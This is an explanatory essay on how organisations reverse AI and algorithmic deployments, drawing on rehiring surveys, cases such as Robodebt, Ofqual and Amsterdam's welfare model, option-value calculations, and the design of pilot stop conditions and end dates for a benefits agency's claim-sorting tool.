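Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, resumed hiring human customer service staff in 2025. Its chief executive admitted that the company had gone too far in using a chatbot to cut costs (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants...*). Klarna kept the chatbot in use alongside the human staff.

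Commonwealth Bank reversed course sooner. In July 2025 it said that a voice bot had reduced the number of calls and made 45 customer service jobs redundant. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were in fact rising and took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, conceded that it hadn't properly considered the needs of the business, and let the affected staff keep their jobs. The reversal was cheap because only a few weeks had passed and the bank didn't have to hire and train 45 new people. It would probably have cost far more a year later.

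Ford's case is easy to exaggerate. Reports in June 2026 said that Ford had brought back 350 "gray beard" engineers after its AI quality tools disappointed, but the figure covers three years, and accounts differ on who the engineers were. SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers* says that many were former employees and others came from suppliers. Bussewitz writes that Ford "hired or promoted" them, so some had never left. Their job was to train younger staff and reprogram the AI tools. Rogelberg's *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (2026) presents them as a way to get more out of AI. Ford repaired its deployment by adding expertise, an option that the director should consider before she ends hers.

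Four firms have tried to measure how often companies rehire. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) and SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026) report the results below. All four firms sell something to employers making staffing decisions, so they have a reason to publicise rehiring.

| Firm | What it sells | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Half | Recruitment and temporary staff | 2,000 hiring managers | 29% of companies had rehired for the same roles they had cut |
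| Orgvue | Workforce planning software | 300 US human resources managers, September 2025 | 32% of organisations that cut jobs in expectation of AI savings later rehired |
| SHL | Tests for job applicants and employees | 2,036 employed adults in the US and UK, June and July 2026 | 16% said AI had replaced them and their employer had later asked them back |
| Gartner | Research and advice for managers | 321 customer service leaders, October 2025 | 20% had reduced staff because of AI |

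SHL's result is hard to believe. The figure was 19.1% among its American respondents, which would be about 30 million people in a workforce of roughly 160 million. Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, counted 121,401 announced job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first ten months of 2026. Its count misses cuts that nobody announced or blamed on AI, but that can hardly explain a 250-fold difference. Many of SHL's respondents probably meant something broader than losing a job to AI. The survey also left out people who lost a job and haven't found another.

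SHL's results are more useful as a hint of what it takes to get people back. Of the roughly 326 people who said they had been asked to return, 51% wanted a substantial pay rise, 42% wanted written guarantees of job security, and 8% (only about 26 people) would refuse to return on any terms.

In Robert Half's survey, 38 per cent of the hiring managers also said they had underestimated the need for human quality control. This is what one would expect if approvers misjudge how much of a job the AI can take over. But the managers were recalling their forecasts after learning the outcome.

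### What a count of reversals leaves out

None of these surveys measures the share of bad deployments that organisations reverse, which is the figure the director most needs. Suppose 1,000 companies cut jobs because of AI and 290 later rehired. The companies may have corrected every bad deployment if there were 290, but at most half if there were 580. The rehiring rate is 29% in both cases, and the survey doesn't establish how many of the other 710 companies should have rehired.

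The 290 will also include companies that rehired because business grew, or because the AI worked well enough to create other jobs, which makes reversals look more common than they are. Other companies will have reversed a decision without telling anyone, which makes reversals look rarer. Lucy Beaumont of SHL told Bussewitz that executives prefer to undo cuts quietly because shareholders may have liked them. Nobody knows which error is larger.

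Forecasts make the evidence on reversals look more certain than it is. Forrester, another research firm, predicted in late 2025 that companies would quietly reverse about half of the layoffs they attributed to AI. Gartner predicts that by 2029 employers will have rehired 30% of the people they replaced with it. Newspapers sometimes place these predictions next to survey results, but the predictions are not counts of actual reversals or rehires.

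### Public systems that governments cancelled

Researchers have studied cancelled government systems more carefully. *Automating Public Services* (2022), by Joanna Redden and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab, a research centre at Cardiff University, covers 61 automated systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. Often the agency had come to doubt that its system worked. In other cases campaigners, journalists or lawsuits pressured it into stopping, and several of these pressures could act at once.

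*The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), by Nari Johnson and colleagues, analysed 40 cases in which organisations gave up an algorithm because of the harm it did or might do. The researchers found six phases, which can repeat. Somebody notices the harm (discovery), works out that the algorithm causes it (diagnosis) and makes it public (dissemination). The organisation and its critics then argue about it (dialogue), the organisation decides what to do (decision), and the system ends (death). On this account, a manager does not face a decision until the first four phases have happened. That fits the idea that old policies survive mainly because nobody asks whether to end them.

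Both studies cover only systems that had ended, so, like the surveys, they can't show how many bad systems stayed in use. They also include algorithms much simpler than today's AI. But they show that systems do get withdrawn, and well-known cases show how widely the speed of withdrawal can vary.

One of the fastest withdrawals was in England, where the pandemic had cancelled the 2020 A-level exams. On 13 August, the exam regulator, Ofqual, issued grades adjusted by a statistical model, which had lowered almost 40% of the grades teachers had proposed. After protests, Ofqual abandoned the model four days later and used the teachers' grades. This was a true withdrawal, and it was quick because teachers had already proposed a grade for every student. By contrast, Britain's Home Office used an algorithm to sort visa applications for about five years before agreeing to stop in August 2020, in response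 to a legal challenge.

Australia's Robodebt scheme kept running despite much clearer warnings. It used a simple calculation, not AI, to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The calculation divided a person's annual income, taken from tax records, evenly across 26 fortnights. For example, someone might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, and earn nothing and properly claim benefits for the other half. The calculation would give her an income of $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she was on benefits, and could produce a debt she didn't owe.

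According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, government lawyers advised in 2014 that using averaged income in this way would be unlawful. The government began a pilot in 2015 and expanded the scheme in 2016. The national ombudsman criticised it in April 2017, and a Senate committee recommended in June 2017 that the government suspend it. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, days before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. In May 2020 it announced that it would refund A$721 million for 470,000 debts.

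Almost two and a half years passed between the Senate committee's recommendation and the end of averaging, although the engineering work did not require that time. The government had counted the scheme's expected savings in its budget, and ending the scheme meant admitting that it had taken money unlawfully. After averaging stopped, officials still had to work out which debts depended on it.

### Users who objected, and a partial ban

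In each of these public cases, outsiders pressed for a system to end, but OpenAI faced pressure to bring one back. When it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, an older model, from ChatGPT's model choices. Many users protested that they had lost a writing partner or a companion, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had underestimated how much the things people liked about GPT-4o mattered to them, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways.

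OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after spending the months before adjusting newer models in response to what users missed about it. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that is still a lot of people.

This was again a substitution, and technically an easy one, but Altman's admission is one of the clearest on record that a company misjudged its users' attachment to a model. OpenAI had more data about its users than the director will have about her caseworkers. It erred by judging the new model on performance when some users cared about tone and familiarity. Caseworkers are less likely to grow fond of a sorting tool, but they may value something that no benchmark measures, such as how it lays out the reasons a claim is doubtful.

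A regulator can also withdraw only part of a system's permission to operate. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides across the country. A week later its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Freeway driving could be stopped separately, so neither the state nor the company had to choose between tolerating the problem and ending the service. Similarly, if the benefits agency keeps simple and doubtful claims in separate queues from the start, the director could withdraw the tool from only the doubtful ones.

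### A checklist of exit costs

Before she approves the tool, the director can estimate each cost in the table below, in money and in weeks. She should do this twice, once for moving to another supplier's AI and once for returning to sorting by hand, because almost all the recent cases cover only the first. She should record who supplied the figures, and date the estimate because staff leave, skills fade and new connections appear. She will need the figures again when she chooses between full approval, a pilot and waiting.

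| Exit cost | What to find out | Where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Integrations | Which systems use the tool's output, which suppliers' products contain the same model, and who would rebuild them | Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven, and contractors struggled to find every use of Claude |
| Contracts | How much notice the agency must give, how long approval of a replacement would take, and whether the supplier could sue | The Pentagon needed new suppliers and security approvals, and was still in court after it had removed Claude |
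| Staff | How many people manual sorting would need, how many of them still work at the agency, and what the others would want in order to return | Commonwealth Bank's staff hadn't left, while half of those asked back in SHL's survey wanted a substantial pay rise |
| Records | Whether the agency can find every claim that the tool affected, and whether anyone has written down the manual procedure | Ofqual already had teachers' grades, while Australia had to identify 470,000 debts |
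| Users | What caseworkers have built around the tool, what they would miss, and which of its mistakes they have learned to catch | Pentagon developers expected to lose their agents, and ChatGPT users demanded GPT-4o back |
| Reputation | Who would have to admit a mistake, and which promised savings the agency would have to give up | Robodebt's savings were in the budget, and companies hide their reversals from shareholders |

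## Choosing between full approval, a pilot and waiting

Once the director has estimated the cost of returning to manual sorting, she can use that estimate to decide how much to approve. She could let the tool sort every claim, try it on some claims for a year, or put off the decision. An approver who thinks she can always withdraw the tool has little reason to run a pilot, because full approval seems just as reversible and brings the benefits sooner.

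### Collingridge's dilemma

The British historian of science David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time they do know, in his words, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma*). In his example, it would have been easy in 1908 to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the harm from leaded petrol. Later generations understood the harm, but by then many other technologies depended on the car.

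Collingridge didn't expect better forecasting to solve this. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) reports that he advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that mistakes are quick and cheap to find and cheap to fix. When nobody could estimate the cost of a correction in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, so that a mistake would waste less money. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling) lists the warning signs he looked for, which were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. By these criteria, the benefits agency should prefer a monthly licence for one office to a five-year contract with custom connections to every system, even if the long contract is cheaper per claim.

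Croy objects that Collingridge gives no way of deciding how much to spend on being able to correct mistakes, which may turn out to be rare or trivial. That decision requires some ability to predict a technology's effects, and Croy argues that people have this ability for most technologies. The electric car was a new technology in 1990, but people could forecast its effects far better than anyone could forecast those of the car in 1908. The sorting tool is more like the electric car, since Nevada and other places already use similar systems. The director can therefore put rough probabilities on how it will turn out and use them to work out what flexibility is worth.

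### The value of deciding later

Economists had found a way to do this a few years before Collingridge's book. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published one version in 1974, and Henry (1974) published another in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who wait can still choose whether to build the road after learning more about the value of the forests, but planners who build it now can't reverse the decision. Henry proved that planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks. The average leaves out the benefit of being able to choose after learning more, which economists call option value.

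Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets this out for two periods. In the first, someone decides whether to commit to a project. Before the second, she learns how good the project is. If she has already committed, she is stuck with it, and if she hasn't, she can take whichever course now looks better. Let *B*₁ be the second-period benefit with the project and *B*₀ the benefit without it. Then

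option value = E[max(*B*₀, *B*₁)] − max(E[*B*₀], E[*B*₁])

where E means the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The first term is what she can expect if she chooses after learning, and the second is what she can expect if she chooses beforehand. The difference is never negative, because someone who has learned more can still make the choice she would have made anyway.

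Suppose the director waits a year before deciding whether to buy a sorting tool. The probability that the tool is good is 0.7. A good tool would gain the agency $15 million, and a bad one would lose it $30 million if the agency can't get rid of it. Not buying the tool gains and loses nothing. If she has learned nothing by then, buying it gains an average of 0.7 × 15 − 0.3 × 30 = $1.5 million, so she buys it. If she has learned whether the tool is good, she buys it only if it is, and the average gain is 0.7 × 15 = $10.5 million. The option value is the difference, $9 million.

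A large option value doesn't always justify waiting. Arrow and Fisher wrote that irreversibility reduces the benefits of a project, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way" (quoted in Fisher and Hanemann, *Quasi-Option Value*, 1985). Under the timing rule in Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), an investor should invest only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information that waiting would bring. OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that there is nothing to gain from waiting if it would bring no information.

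The director therefore has to ask where the information would come from. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish between information that people can get without starting a project and information that they can get only by starting it. Biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants while the forest stands, but an oil company has to drill a well to find out how much oil there is. The director can learn from other agencies' results without buying anything. But to find out how the tool copes with her own claimants' forms, or whether her own caseworkers will check its work, the agency has to use it, and a pilot lets it do so before full approval.

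### The agency's calculation

The figures below are invented. They are in millions of dollars, cover the tool's whole life and include its effects on claimants. The tool is good with probability 0.7. If the director gives full approval, a good tool gains 20. A bad tool loses 30 if the agency keeps it, and 5 plus the exit cost, *X*, if the agency withdraws it. Let *w* be the chance that the agency actually withdraws a bad tool. Then

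value of full approval = 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × [*w*(5 + *X*) + (1 − *w*) × 30]

The colleague who says the agency can always switch the tool off assumes that *w* is 1 and *X* is small. If *X* is 2, full approval is worth 14 − 0.3 × 7 = 11.9.

A pilot gains only 15 if the tool is good, because most claimants wait longer for the benefits. If the tool is bad and the agency ends the pilot, the loss is 3. But agencies don't always end bad pilots, so suppose there is a 0.1 chance that this one continues, expands and loses the full 30.

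value of the pilot = 0.7 × 15 − 0.3 × (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 30) = 8.79

On the colleague's assumptions, the director should give full approval. But suppose her opinion of the tool stays the same, she uses her checklist to estimate an exit cost of 12, and what she has heard from other agencies suggests only a 50% chance that hers would withdraw a bad tool. Full approval is then worth 14 − 0.3 × (0.5 × 17 + 0.5 × 30) = 6.95, and the pilot is the better choice.

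| Chance of withdrawing a bad tool | Exit cost | Full approval | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 11.90 | 8.79 |
| 100% | 12 | 8.90 | 8.79 |
| 50% | 2 | 8.45 | 8.79 |
| 50% | 12 | 6.95 | 8.79 |

Correcting either assumption alone brings the two choices almost level. In general, full approval beats the pilot only if

*w* > 12.63 / (25 − *X*)

For full approval to be better than the pilot, the agency has to be more than about 55% likely to withdraw a bad tool if the exit cost is 2, and more than about 97% likely if it is 12. Few approvers could honestly promise 97%. Above an exit cost of about 12.4, the pilot is better even if withdrawal is certain. Above 25, withdrawing a bad tool would cost more than keeping it, so the agency would be right to keep it.

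These assumptions also affect how confident she must be that a tool is good before she approves it. If withdrawal is certain and costs 2, full approval is the best choice for any tool with more than about a 26% chance of being good. If withdrawal costs 12 and is only 50% likely, that threshold rises to about 78%. A director who wrongly believes that withdrawal is easy could therefore approve tools that she thinks will probably fail.

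Waiting a year is worth 10.5, more than an immediate pilot, if other agencies' results will by then have shown whether the tool is good, as in the earlier example. If the results are inconclusive, the director's best option will be to start a pilot a year late, which is worth about 5.3 if the delay has reduced the gain from a good tool to 10. Waiting is therefore better than an immediate pilot only if the chance of conclusive results is more than about two in three.

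The calculation depends on estimates of the tool's gains and losses, which may be less accurate than the estimate of the exit cost. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than valuing the forests properly. The director should vary every figure in the calculation, including the 0.7, before she relies on the result.

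### What makes a pilot informative

Amsterdam tested a system much like the director's on real welfare applications. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes Smart Check, a model that scored applications on 15 characteristics and picked out those that investigators should examine. The city wanted it eventually to replace the caseworkers who made this first selection. Smart Check was meant to flag fewer people than the caseworkers did, and a larger share of the applications it flagged were supposed to contain errors.

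In its first tests, in 2022, Amsterdam's model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also checked its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. Data scientists then adjusted the training data until the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often. But the city scrapped the model after a trial on live applications, in which it was still biased and did no better than the caseworkers, according to Lighthouse Reports, one of the news organisations that investigated it.

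The city measured its caseworkers as well as the model, so it could tell which made fewer mistakes. If it had stopped at laboratory tests, it might have believed that it had fixed the bias.

A pilot must also include enough claims to show whether the tool is bad. The calculation above assumed a 90% chance that the agency ends a bad pilot, which requires about a 95% chance of detecting that the tool is bad and about a 95% chance of acting on that finding. Suppose caseworkers wrongly delay 5% of claims and the tool wrongly delays 7%. If the agency assigns claims at random and accepts the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, it needs about 3,700 claims in each group for a 95% chance of detecting the difference. If the tool wrongly delays 10%, it needs about 700 in each group. A month in a small office might therefore provide enough claims to reliably detect a 10% error rate but not a 7% one.

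Beyond that size, the agency learns less from each additional claim. Fisher and Hanemann similarly argue that how much exploratory development is worthwhile depends on how quickly the information it yields diminishes. Once the director has enough claims to answer her question, expanding the pilot mostly adds to the exit cost.

The pilot should also test the tool under ordinary working conditions. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) proposes checking whether an institution is ready for an AI system as well as whether the system works. It warns of systems that succeed in a pilot but that nobody can maintain once the project's funding ends, and of human review that exists only in name. A pilot staffed by volunteers, with the supplier's engineers on hand, will not reveal either problem. The director should run the pilot in a typical office, include the busiest month, and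 count how often caseworkers overrule the tool.

Even a good pilot shows little about how hard it would be to stop using the tool after full deployment, because most caseworkers still sort claims by hand during the pilot and few other systems use the tool's output. A pilot therefore resolves only part of Collingridge's dilemma. It provides early evidence of errors, but evidence of dependence still has to come from agencies that have used such a tool for years.

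### How pilots become permanent

France's experiment with AI video surveillance shows how a trial can outlast its end date. Its original authorisation ran until 31 March 2025. Renaissance Numérique (2024), a French think tank, reports that by May 2024 a draft law already proposed extending it to 2027. At that point, the Paris Olympics, where the authorities later used the software, had not begun, and the official evaluation, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), was eight months away.

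Proposals to extend the experiment continued after the evaluation. Lahmar, a member of parliament, called the findings very mixed in a written question to the interior minister, *Prolonger l'expérimentation de la VSA est inefficace et liberticide !*, and objected to another bill that would extend the experiment to 2027. A 2026 amendment published by the Assemblée nationale proposed replacing 2027 with 2030. *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), by La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group that opposes the technology, lists this kind of surveillance among the main measures of a security law that France's Constitutional Council largely upheld that summer.

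An extension can be reasonable if a trial gave unclear results and a longer one would give better evidence. But politicians can't have that reason if they propose the extension before the trial has produced any results. Amsterdam's officials knew before the live test that they would have to cancel the project if they couldn't correct its bias. Two cases aren't enough to show that this explains the different outcomes. Amsterdam was also acting after a national scandal over an algorithm that had wrongly accused parents of benefit fraud, while people who wanted more surveillance supported France's trial.

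At the benefits agency, a pilot could become permanent without a vote. After three good months, a manager might move the pilot office's claims sorters to other work. An engineer might connect the queue to the letter-writing software to save everyone time, and the agency might accept the supplier's discount for a longer contract. Each step is sensible if the agency is going to keep the tool, but each also makes the agency more likely to keep it whatever the results show. The director can forbid all three until she has seen the results, though she would have to accept that the pilot will look less efficient.

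If she doesn't, the pilot may not be worth running. Let *e* be the chance that the agency ends a bad pilot. With the invented figures,

value of the pilot = 1.5 + 8.1*e*

At *e* = 0.9, this gives 8.79, as before. When exit costs 12 and is 50% likely, full approval is worth 6.95. The pilot is worth less than that once *e* falls below about 0.67, because it delays the benefits without reducing the risk enough to make up for the delay.

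### The case against too much caution

Waiting can cause irreversible harm. The OECD makes this point about climate policy, where acting too early may permanently waste money but acting too late may allow irreversible warming. A claimant who is evicted while her application sits in a manual queue doesn't get her home back when the agency buys a better system. The calculation already includes an average cost of 0.7 × 5 = $3.5 million for the pilot's smaller gain from a good tool, and people like her bear some of that cost.

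David Mussington, a former senior official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, argues that institutions wrongly treat waiting as safe, a mistake he calls the deferral trap. According to SC World's summary of his argument, *The deferral trap*, while institutions wait, attackers improve, the institutions' staff gain no experience with AI, and other organisations write the standards. The lack of experience makes waiting a trap, because an institution that waits in order to adopt AI responsibly may never develop the expertise to do so.

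The argument is strongest in cybersecurity, where an opponent gains from every delay. A benefits agency has no such opponent when it sorts claims, though it may when it looks for fraud. The point about expertise applies in both fields, since caseworkers who have never used a sorting tool will find it hard to judge one. But that point is mainly an argument against waiting, since a pilot would give them that experience. Mussington himself recommends "governed adoption", in which people must exercise judgment before anyone acts on a consequential output. He doesn't estimate how much harm delay does, so the director would have to do that for her own agency.

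Status quo bias can also lead people to refuse AI. Before approval, sorting claims by hand is the existing arrangement, so the bias works against the tool, though it would favor keeping the tool once it was in use. A committee might demand proof that the tool wrongly delays fewer than 5% of claims without having counted how many its own staff wrongly delay. Amsterdam's check on its caseworkers guards against this. So does the reversal test, in which people who oppose a change consider whether they would also oppose a change in the opposite direction.

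Pilots can also drag on because an institution can't decide to expand them. Legara and colleagues describe two AI projects in a large public school system, one that estimates children's body measurements from photographs and one that checks their reading aloud for early signs of learning difficulties. The first had data and an early model within two months, but then spent more than six months getting access to more schools. Both worked well enough technically to continue, yet neither had moved beyond a limited pilot. Some of the conditions that held them back, such as rules on who could see a child's risk score, were good ones, but in the meantime children whom a working system could have helped went without it.

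Heavy procedure also makes little sense for a decision that is easy to reverse. In Amazon's shareholder letter for 2015, Jeff Bezos complained that large companies put reversible decisions ("two-way doors") through the slow process meant for irreversible ones ("one-way doors"), and so become timid and less inventive. With the agency's figures, if exit really costs $2 million and withdrawal from a bad tool is 90% likely, full approval is worth $11.21 million. Insisting on a pilot would then waste about $2.4 million on average. For a smaller tool on a monthly licence that only suggests priorities to one team, a committee review could cost more than the largest possible loss from using the tool.

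Bezos discussed the opposite mistake only in a footnote, where he wrote that companies that habitually use the quick process for irreversible decisions "go extinct before they get large". A public agency usually survives this mistake, so it can be stuck with the result for years. In the next year's letter, Amazon's *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, he advised people to make most decisions with about 70% of the information they would like, because being wrong may do less harm than being slow "if you're good at course correcting". Before following that advice, the director should find out how many systems her agency has withdrawn because they didn't work.

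## Fixing stop conditions and an end date at approval

When the director signs off on a pilot or full approval, she can write down which results would make the agency stop using the tool and when its permission to use it will expire. These stop conditions and end dates are easiest to set before deployment, when she has no disappointing results to explain and nobody's work depends on the tool. But they are only useful if they change what people do later.

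### Techniques for letting go of a failing project

*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared ways of making people respond to bad results. Participants made an investment decision, learned that it was going badly and then decided how much more to commit. The experiment tested six instructions, summarised in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment* (Pala, Vriens and Vennix).

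| Technique | Instruction | Further investment after bad results |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum targets | Set target levels, and change policy if you miss them | Fell |
| Process accountability | Others will judge how well you make the decision | Fell |
| Threat reduction | Reassurance that eases the worry about having to justify yourself | Fell |
| Thorough analysis | Outline the pros and cons of each option before deciding | No clear fall |
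| Link to ability | Your decisions are a reliable sign of your abilities | No clear fall |
| Outcome accountability | Others will judge how well your first investment turns out | Rose |

The fourth instruction, which resembles an ordinary business case, made no clear difference. The last made matters worse, and it resembles the way many organisations judge managers. Both results fit Staw's idea that people escalate to justify themselves, since judging someone by how her first choice turned out gives her more reason to defend it.

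The accountability results, however, have not been replicated. *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, and records it as failed. They followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could and found no effect, so they ran a second experiment with a stronger manipulation and again found none. They tested only accountability, and the atlas lists no attempt to repeat the results for minimum targets or threat reduction.

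*Process Accountability as a De-Escalation Technique*, by Moser, Wolff and Soucek, gives some support for process accountability. In the study, 76 students mentored an imaginary trainee through eight rounds of mostly bad reports, and after each round they could keep, dismiss or transfer him. Some of the students expected to explain their decision process to a committee of experts. This expectation did more to make them give up on him in the later rounds than in the early ones, apparently because they first wanted enough information to defend a decision. A director at the benefits agency who knows that a committee will question her methods might therefore let a bad tool run for several more months while she collects evidence.

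Threat reduction may not reduce escalation in practice. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested a related idea in a working organisation and found that lowering the risk attached to a project's failure made no such difference. The director loses nothing by writing in the approval that ending use of the tool under a stop condition will count as good management, but she shouldn't rely on that to prevent escalation.

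Minimum targets are the closest of the six to a stop condition, and who sets them may matter. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding and colleagues (1997) ran experiments in which senior executives decided whether to drop a failing new product. The executives were strongly biased towards carrying on, and neither better information nor committing at launch to a stopping rule they had written themselves did much to reduce that bias. Committing to a rule that was already fixed reduced it much more, and bringing in a new decision-maker reduced it slightly more again, though neither removed it.

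This conflicts with Simonson and Staw, whose participants set their own targets and did hold back. The executives may have written rules that were easy to satisfy, or found reasons why their rule didn't apply. The second experiment by Lee and colleagues also gives some reason to involve someone else. On a 100-point scale, people who had set their own goal and missed it rated their willingness to continue at 85 on average, compared with 66 for people who had inherited the same goal. Differences in how responsible they felt didn't explain the gap. A goal isn't a stopping rule, but it's safer for the director to propose her thresholds and for someone else to fix them.

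Budgets can also act as stop conditions. In *The Effect of an Initial Budget and Schedule Goal on Software*, Lee, Keil and Kasi (2012) gave 349 IT professionals a troubled software project. Those with a very specific or very demanding budget and schedule were less willing to continue it. The effect depended on how committed they were to these goals. A limit such as "at most $500,000 on connecting the tool to other software, by 30 June" should therefore restrain the agency more than "reasonable integration costs".

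But a stop condition should state the worst performance the agency will accept, not an ambitious target. In another study that Lee and colleagues describe, harder goals made people escalate more, until the goals seemed impossible. If the director announces that the tool will eventually sort 99% of claims correctly, staff may keep spending to get there.

### Writing the condition

A usable stop condition has five parts: a measure, a threshold, a source of data, a person who must act and the action they must take. If the director leaves any of these vague, people will have to decide it after a bad result, when they have most reason to favour the tool.

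| Part | Too vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Poor accuracy | Claims that the tool put in the wrong queue and that the agency paid late as a result |
| Threshold | An unacceptable level | 16 or more in a month's sample of 500 |
| Data source | The supplier's dashboard | A random sample drawn by the agency's internal auditors, which experienced caseworkers re-sort without seeing the tool's answer |
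| Person | Management | The head of claims, or her named deputy if she is away |
| Action | Review the situation | Return doubtful claims to manual sorting within two working days |

The agency must be able to carry out the action. If it no longer has enough people to sort doubtful claims by hand, the head of claims will look for a reason to ignore the threshold, and she may be right to. The exit-cost checklist should show whether two working days is realistic.

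The stop condition also needs a rule for missing data. A busy agency may stop auditing the tool long before it stops using it. A month with no audit records no errors, so it would not trigger the condition. The director can fix this by treating any month with fewer than 500 checks as a breach.

People need to know what to monitor as well as when to act. Pala and colleagues had students defend a supermarket's discount strategy in writing, told them it was failing, and let them invest up to €1 million in it. Students who received no help invested an average of €624,000. Those given a list of the important factors to monitor invested €489,000, and those given a diagram of how the factors affected one another invested €433,000. The analysis included 116 students. Only the diagram group invested clearly less than the group with no help, and the difference between the diagram and list groups could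 be due to chance.

### What 16 errors can show

Suppose the director considers it acceptable for the tool's mistakes to make 2% of payments late, but not 4%. This is a narrower kind of error than the wrongful delays used to plan the pilot. In a sample of 500, she should expect 10 errors from an acceptable tool and 20 from a bad one, so 16 looks like a sensible trigger. But an acceptable tool will sometimes have an unlucky sample, and a bad one a lucky sample. If the true error rate is *p*, then

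chance of at least 16 errors = 1 − Σ C(500, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(500 − *k*)

where the sum runs from *k* = 0 to *k* = 15, and C(500, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* claims from 500. In a spreadsheet, 1 − BINOM.DIST(15, 500, 0.02, TRUE) gives the answer for a 2% error rate.

Each month, the acceptable tool has a 4.7% chance of setting off a false alarm, and the bad tool has an 84.9% chance of being detected. A tool with a 3% error rate sets off the alarm in 43% of months, and the director hasn't said whether she would accept such a tool.

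A 4.7% risk sounds small, but the agency runs it every month. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.047)^12 = 0.44

Over three years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 82%. If every alarm stops the tool, the agency will probably stop an acceptable tool at some point. Staff will then learn that alarms mean little, and the head of claims will have a good argument for raising the threshold before a real alarm arrives.

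One remedy is to stop the tool only after breaches in two consecutive months. This cuts the yearly chance of wrongly stopping an acceptable tool to 2.3%, but it lets a bad tool run for at least two months. Another is to check a second random sample of 500 from the same month immediately after the first breach, and to stop the tool if that sample also contains 16 or more errors.

| Rule | Stops an acceptable tool within a year | Stops a bad tool by month 1 | By month 2 | By month 3 |
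|---|---|---|---|---|
| One breach | 44% | 85% | 98% | 99.7% |
| Breaches in two consecutive months | 2.3% | 0% | 72% | 83% |
| One breach, confirmed by an immediate second sample | 2.6% | 72% | 92% | 98% |

Stopping after a single breach catches a bad tool in 1.2 months on average, while waiting for two consecutive breaches takes 2.6 months. If the tool sorts 10,000 claims a month, a 4% error rate causes 200 more late payments a month than a 2% rate, so the slower rule leads to almost 280 more late payments. The second sample avoids most of that delay, and while the tool is acceptable, the agency will need a second sample only about every 21 months.

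These figures hold only if the tool's error rate stays the same from month to month. If it rises every January because claims are more complicated then, false alarms will cluster, so breaches in two consecutive months will be more common than the table shows. If some claims are still sorted by hand, the auditors should also check a sample of those from the same month to see whether people's error rate rose too.

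### End dates

A stop condition catches only problems that the director thought to measure. An end date also covers those she didn't foresee, because she has to decide whether to continue even if no stop condition has been met.

Legislatures have long set such dates through sunset clauses. Baugus and Bose (2015) report in *Sunset Legislation in the States* that in American states these clauses can apply to regulatory boards as well as laws, and that the time between renewals varies by state. The legal scholar Gersen favours temporary laws for newly recognised risks, because legislators can use what they learn in the meantime and may be less prone to some biases. Most governments still use end dates selectively. The German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung studied nine countries and the EU and found only a few cases where a time limit was standard for all regulations.

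Sunset laws have had mixed results in American states. Colorado passed one of the first comprehensive ones in 1976, hoping to end wasteful programmes. According to the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, by the economist Ryan Quandt, enthusiasm had faded by the 1990s, and several states repealed their laws or replaced them with audits. The first round of reviews probably eliminated agencies of little value that had built up over time. After that, agencies learned how to survive a review, and renewal became routine.

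Quandt and a co-author also estimate that sunset laws raised a state's output per person by about 27% within ten years, with the gains tapering off about five years after adoption. It is hard to believe that reviewing agencies could raise output that much, and the estimate becomes noticeably smaller when they leave out states without a good match for comparison. Quandt's design advice doesn't depend on that number. He recommends requiring a positive vote to renew, avoiding automatic extensions and making expiry a real possibility.

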